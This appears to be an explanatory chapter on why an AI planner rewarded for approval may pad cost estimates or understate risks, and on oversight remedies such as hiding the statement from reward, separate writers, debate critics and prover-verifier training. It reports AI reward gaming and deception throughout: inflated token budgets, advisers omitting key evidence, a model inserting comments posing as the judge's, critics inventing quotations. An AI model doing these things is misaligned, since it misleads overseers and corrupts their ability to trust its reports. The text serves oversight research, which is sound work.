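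One language model learned during training to pad its token estimates. In *SelfBudgeter*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to state how many tokens it would need for a mathematics problem and then solve the problem within a tolerance of that budget. To discourage waste, they gave correct answers the highest reward when their length was at the bottom of the permitted range. With a tolerance of 50%, a correct 500-token solution therefore earned the most if the model had asked for 1,000 tokens. The model first learned to match its budget to the length of its answers, then began to inflate the budget.

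Li and colleagues responded by tightening the tolerance during training until it reached 10%. Even at 10%, the same formula makes the best budget about 11% larger than the solution. They also penalised budgets longer than the original model's own correct solution. No reviewer approved these budgets, so the result shows that a reward can teach padding, but not how often approval would teach it. Without such a reward, agents tend to underestimate the resources they will use, as Lin and colleagues found when they measured agents' forecasts.

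Whether a planner pads or understates depends on the balance between approval and the overrun penalty. Suppose a migration is equally likely to cost anything from \$80,000 to \$120,000, and each extra \$1,000 in the stated cost $s$ lowers the chance of approval by one percentage point. The developer pays 1 for approval and subtracts $\lambda$ for each \$1,000 of overrun, running rejected plans on a copy so that the penalty applies to every plan. Raising the figure by \$1,000 loses 0.01 in approval and saves $\lambda$ whenever the real cost $c$ turns out higher, so the planner does best where

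$$\lambda\,P(c > s) = 0.01$$

| Penalty per \$1,000 of overrun | Stated cost | Chance of an overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0125 | \$88,000 | 80% |
| 0.02 | \$100,000 | 50% |
| 0.04 | \$110,000 | 25% |

If reviewers ignored cost, any penalty at all would push the stated cost up to \$120,000.

This is a special case of a scheme that Soviet planners introduced in 1971 to stop factory managers from asking for easy targets. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analysed its bonus formula and noted that it could also draw honest cost estimates from government contractors. In terms of cost, the manager earns $\beta$ for each dollar by which the promised cost is lower, earns $\alpha$ for each dollar saved beyond the promise, and loses $\gamma$ for each dollar of overrun. If $0 < \alpha < \beta < \gamma$, a manager who knows the cost exactly does best by stating it. One who is unsure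 chooses the figure for which

$$P(c \le s) = \frac{\gamma - \beta}{\gamma - \alpha}$$

The planner in the table has $\alpha = 0$ and $\gamma = \lambda$. Its $\beta$ measures how much a lower price improves the chance of approval, so it depends on the reviewers. The developer can estimate $\beta$ from past decisions and set the penalty at twice that value, which makes the planner state the median cost. But if reviewers become less concerned about money, $\beta$ falls and the planner begins to pad its estimates, even though its knowledge of migrations hasn't changed. A bonus for finishing under budget strengthens the incentive to pad, and once $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, the planner gains by padding at any level of $s$.

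The same planner can pad its budget and understate its risks, because the company sees every overrun but learns little from a single migration about whether the stated risk was accurate.

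## Who writes the risk and cost statement

A planner that writes its own risk and cost statement can win approval by changing a number in it. A developer can weaken the incentive to do so by changing who writes the statement or what the reward depends on. The table compares four arrangements for the database plan, which has a true 10% chance of losing a day of orders.

| Who writes the statement | Does training reward the writer for stating 5%? | What can still make the figure too low |
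|---|---|---|
| The planner, rewarded for approval | Yes | The approval reward itself |
| The planner, with the statement hidden from the reward | Not directly | Habits learned while writing steps that win approval |
| A separate model, not rewarded for approval | No | Missing information, shared blind spots, selection |
| The planner, facing a rival rewarded for exposing faults | Less often, if the rival is good | Faults the rival misses or can't prove |

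### One adviser arguing its own case

A reviewer who has only the planner's account is in a *consultancy*, a setup in which one adviser argues for an answer and a less capable or less informed judge decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in this position. Researchers introduced consultancy as a baseline for *debate*, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers.

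Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had AI advisers answer questions about a science-fiction story for judges who couldn't read it. To make an adviser more persuasive without training it, they had it draft several arguments and used another model to pick the most convincing. AI judges who heard only one adviser became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive, because advisers improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. When people who heard only one adviser got the answer wrong, the most common reason was that they hadn't got the adviser to quote the key passages. An adviser could mislead them by not mentioning a passage, much as a planner can leave a failed trial out of a plan.

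*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) went further and trained the single adviser to persuade. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo, adjusted because the original agreed with the adviser 72% of the time. Training the adviser raised the judge's rate of agreement with it from 36% to about 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate. The trained adviser also quoted about 70% less of the story, although this was barely statistically significant. In its second speech, 98% of the material it quoted repeated its first speech.

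In both experiments the researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, which is harsher than plan review, where the planner chooses what to propose and is often right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, looked separately at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. It chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, but the judges were about as convinced when it was wrong as when it was right. Rewarding an adviser for that kind of approval would not make correct answers more common.

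### Hiding the statement from the reward

The simplest change is to let the planner keep writing the statement but leave the statement out of the reward. One reviewer sees only the steps of the migration and approves or rejects them, and that decision trains the planner. Another sees the whole plan, including the statement, and decides whether to run it. If the developer also rewards results, rejected plans have to run on a copy of the database. Otherwise, the statement will still affect the reward by influencing which plans run.

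The order in which the planner writes the two parts then matters. Let $a$ be the steps, $x$ the statement and $R(a)$ the reward for the steps. If the statement comes after the steps, the average update to the statement's words is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(x\mid a)\right] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi(x\mid a)\mid a\right]\big] = 0$$

The inner average is zero because of the same cancellation that decoupled approval relies on. The cancellation fails if the statement comes first, because the steps then depend on the statement. A planner that opens with "no serious risk" may then describe the copying more smoothly, and approval of that description also reinforces the opening. The developer can prevent this by putting the statement last or excluding its words from the update.

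Neither precaution separates the two outputs completely, because the same network writes both. Training on the steps changes the network's parameters $\theta$, and the statement depends on those parameters too. Let $J$ be the average reward for the steps, $U$ the average understatement and $\eta$ the size of a small training step. Then

$$\Delta U \approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta U \cdot \nabla_\theta J$$

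Understatement stays the same only if the two gradients are at right angles, and nothing in the training ensures that. If reviewers prefer steps described with confidence, training that makes the steps sound more confident may do the same to the risk and cost statement. Training could also reduce understatement, for example if reviewers reward steps that include careful checks.

Experiments have found that training a model on one kind of output can also change related outputs, though none has yet shown this for hidden risk statements. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded models for calling sound functions correct, the models also became more likely to call buggy ones correct. Researchers who train one network to play two opposing roles have also suspected that the roles interfere with each other, but they haven't isolated this effect from other causes.

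Hiding the statement may also fail if the planner thinks a grader will read it. In an example from OpenAI's work on reward-seeking, a late training checkpoint was asked for a random odd number and shown what looked like a stray note describing a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. A planner like this might write a low figure for risk because it imagines a grader, even if the real reward never depends on that figure.

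Developers can also make mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several incidents in which training accidentally put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Redwood warns that reasoning trained under this pressure can become misleading, and that later models trained on examples of it may inherit the problem. A company would need to check regularly that nothing used to set the reward includes the risk statement.

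Even perfect hiding only removes a pressure towards low figures. It doesn't reward the planner for accurate estimates, so the developer still has to train those estimates on outcomes.

### Giving the job to a separate model

A model separate from the planner reads the migration plan and writes the risk and cost statement. This model's reward doesn't depend on approval, and it has its own parameters, so training the planner can't change how it writes. Giving the planner's network a second prompt to write the statement would not be enough, because the two roles would still share parameters.

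A writer separate from the planner still needs its own source of information. If it sees only the plan's steps, it won't know about a failed trial that the planner left out. The developer can give it direct access to the server logs and a list of every trial the planner has run, but without enough time and computing power to examine them, it will depend on the planner's summary.

Two models from the same family may also miss the same problems. Suppose the planner and the writer each overlook the gap in the copying step 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook it 9% of the time. With a correlation $\rho$ between their mistakes, the chance is

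$$0.3^2 + \rho\,(0.3)(0.7)$$

At $\rho = 0.75$ this is about 25%, so the second model adds little protection. A model from another company might make mistakes that are more independent, but that needs testing, since developers train their models on much of the same text.

Approval can still influence the statement through the choice of writer, even if no writer was rewarded for approval. A company that tries five writers and keeps the one whose plans reviewers approve most often will tend to keep one that states low risks. If the writers' average risk figures have a standard deviation of one percentage point and reviewers favour the lowest, the chosen writer will state risks about 1.2 points below the group's average. The company can avoid this by choosing the writer whose past forecasts were most accurate.

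The planner may also learn to influence the writer. If the planner's reward still depends on approval, and approval depends on the writer's figure, training favours plans whose risk or cost the writer underestimates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, show how strongly a model can adapt to a fixed, weaker judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems, with approval from the smaller Flash Lite as the reward. The model learned to insert comments that posed as the judge's. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

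A migration planner could add a note to its steps saying that an earlier risk review had found no problems. Giving the writer only the commands, without the planner's comments, would remove the easiest way for the planner to influence the risk statement. Commands can still hide a gap, so the developer would also have to check the writer's statements against real failures as the planner changes.

### Paying a rival to find the fault

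In the last arrangement, a rival reads the planner's migration plan and statement and earns reward for exposing faults. In the earlier example, reviewers approved 80% of plans that omitted the lost orders and 60% of those that disclosed them. Suppose the rival exposes an omission with probability $f$, and exposure cuts the chance of approval to 20%. A plan that omits the risk is then approved with probability $0.8 - 0.6f$, so the planner has a better chance of approval if it discloses the risk when $f$ is above one third.

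That calculation assumes that the rival can't convince reviewers of faults that don't exist. Suppose it does so with probability $g$ against a plan that discloses the lost orders, again cutting approval to 20%. Disclosure then wins approval with probability $0.6 - 0.4g$. If the rival exposes half of all omissions, omitting the risk wins approval 50% of the time, so disclosure is better only while $g$ is below 25%. If the rival can discredit any plan, approval is 20% whether or not the planner discloses the risk, so the planner has no incentive to disclose it.

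Most of the early evidence for rivals comes from comparisons between debate and consultancy. The table shows how accurately judges answered two-choice questions about stories they couldn't read.

| Study | Judge | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposing advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | AI model | not given | 68% | 77% |

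Making the advisers more persuasive had the opposite effect in debate to its effect in consultancy. As Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments for both sides, AI judges became more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates, and their judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. The debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story after training as before, whereas the single adviser had quoted less after training.

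Much of this advantage came from hearing both sides, and little from the advisers answering each other. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge two speeches written independently for opposite answers, it was right 75% of the time, two percentage points less than in debate. A company could therefore get much of the benefit from two independent statements, one for a migration and one against it.

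These story experiments suit debate because software can verify quotations and the advisers know something the judge doesn't. Across nine tasks, the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser assigned a side at random. Judges also did better with debate than alone when the advisers had an article that the judge lacked. In mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where judges and advisers had the same material, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Plan review is closer to the story task when advisers can quote the server logs, but if the danger lies in how the steps fit together, it is more like the tasks where everyone had the same material.

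The newest test with people gave a similar but weaker result. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on little-known scientific and technological developments, with groups arranged so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advisers. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. People still made many mistakes after hearing both sides, since 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

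AI judges benefited less consistently from debate. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding judges did not reliably help AI panels, whereas a weighted vote among several people had an accuracy of 65.3%, compared with 45.8% for one person. A company that replaces its human reviewers with a weaker model may therefore lose much of what a rival could add.

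*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the uneven results. In its experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic, which was not assigned a side, then agreed or disagreed with the solution. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected correct ones about as often as they did without the critic.

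In the helpful pairings, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement without investigating it. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but a company can test for both conditions before using a rival. It can plant gaps in old migration plans, count how many the rival and the reviewers each find, and record how often reviewers check what the rival reports. One critique gave nearly all the benefit in these experiments, so the test doesn't need several rounds of argument.

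### What training does to the rival

A rival that is rewarded whenever the judge rejects the plan is also trained on a judge's opinion, but with the reward reversed. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one model played both the solver and the critic. If the solver received a reward of $r$ from the judge, the critic received $1-r$. The training did not use reference answers known to be correct.

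With the critic present, the judge stayed much better at recognising wrong solutions, and the solver's accuracy held up through further training. Peak accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, while a model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%. Avoiding the later decline matters more for planners, because a developer who can't measure true risk wouldn't know when to stop training.

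In early experiments with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because attacking them earned it more reward. Against a weaker judge, it often bluffed by inventing quotations or claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Even so, the solver became more accurate with a critic than without one, and more accurate still when it could reply.

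A fixed critic did no better than no critic, so a rival that critiques migration plans may need to train alongside the planner. To discourage it from inventing faults, the company could reward it only for faults that also appear in a trial copy. Training a critic to be both right and convincing may be slow, however. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded one for persuading the judge of the true verdict, it made little progress, although the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when it didn't have to persuade anyone.

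### Training plans that a weaker model can check

*Prover–verifier training* is meant to make honest work easier to recognise. A prover writes solutions, and a smaller verifier estimates whether each one is correct. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a prover's work checkable if its solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them (*completeness*), and if the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any similar prover can write (*soundness*). Real models can only approximate these conditions.

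The researchers used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers and trained in rounds. Each round began by training a new verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They then trained a model to play two roles, a helpful prover rewarded for correct and convincing solutions and a sneaky prover rewarded for wrong but convincing ones. The next round's verifier learned from both provers' solutions. In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier.

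The result carried over to people, who had 45 seconds to check each solution. Over the rounds, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately. They got worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors, though this comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws. When a model was trained only to get the right answer, it became more accurate, but its solutions became harder for people to check. Rewarding the prover only for the verifier's approval made the verifier somewhat more robust over the rounds, but a pilot with similar possible flaws found no clear benefit for human judges.

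Training for checkability lowered accuracy in this experiment. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss by using separate models for correctness and checkability. They trained a solver to be correct, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator's answers were right 56.9% of the time, nearly the same as the solver's 57.0%. A single model trained to do both was right only 22.3% of the time, perhaps partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

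This is the closest experiment to having a separate model write the risk statement, and it shows a danger in asking that model to be both faithful and convincing. The translator had to keep the solver's answer even when it was wrong. Kim and Lee's reward penalised proofs of wrong answers, but it penalised the convincing ones less, so the translator still had an incentive to defend the solver's mistakes. A model that writes the risk statement needs to be free to contradict the planner. Kim and Lee also didn't test the translations with people, so they don't show that the translations help a human reviewer.

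To apply prover–verifier training to migrations, a developer needs plans whose faults are already known. It could insert gaps into sound plans, train a sneaky planner to hide them, and train a small verifier to find them. The helpful planner would then learn to lay out the copying step so that the verifier can check whether any orders could be lost. The method is harder to apply to the 10% estimate, because there is no known correct figure to train the verifier on.
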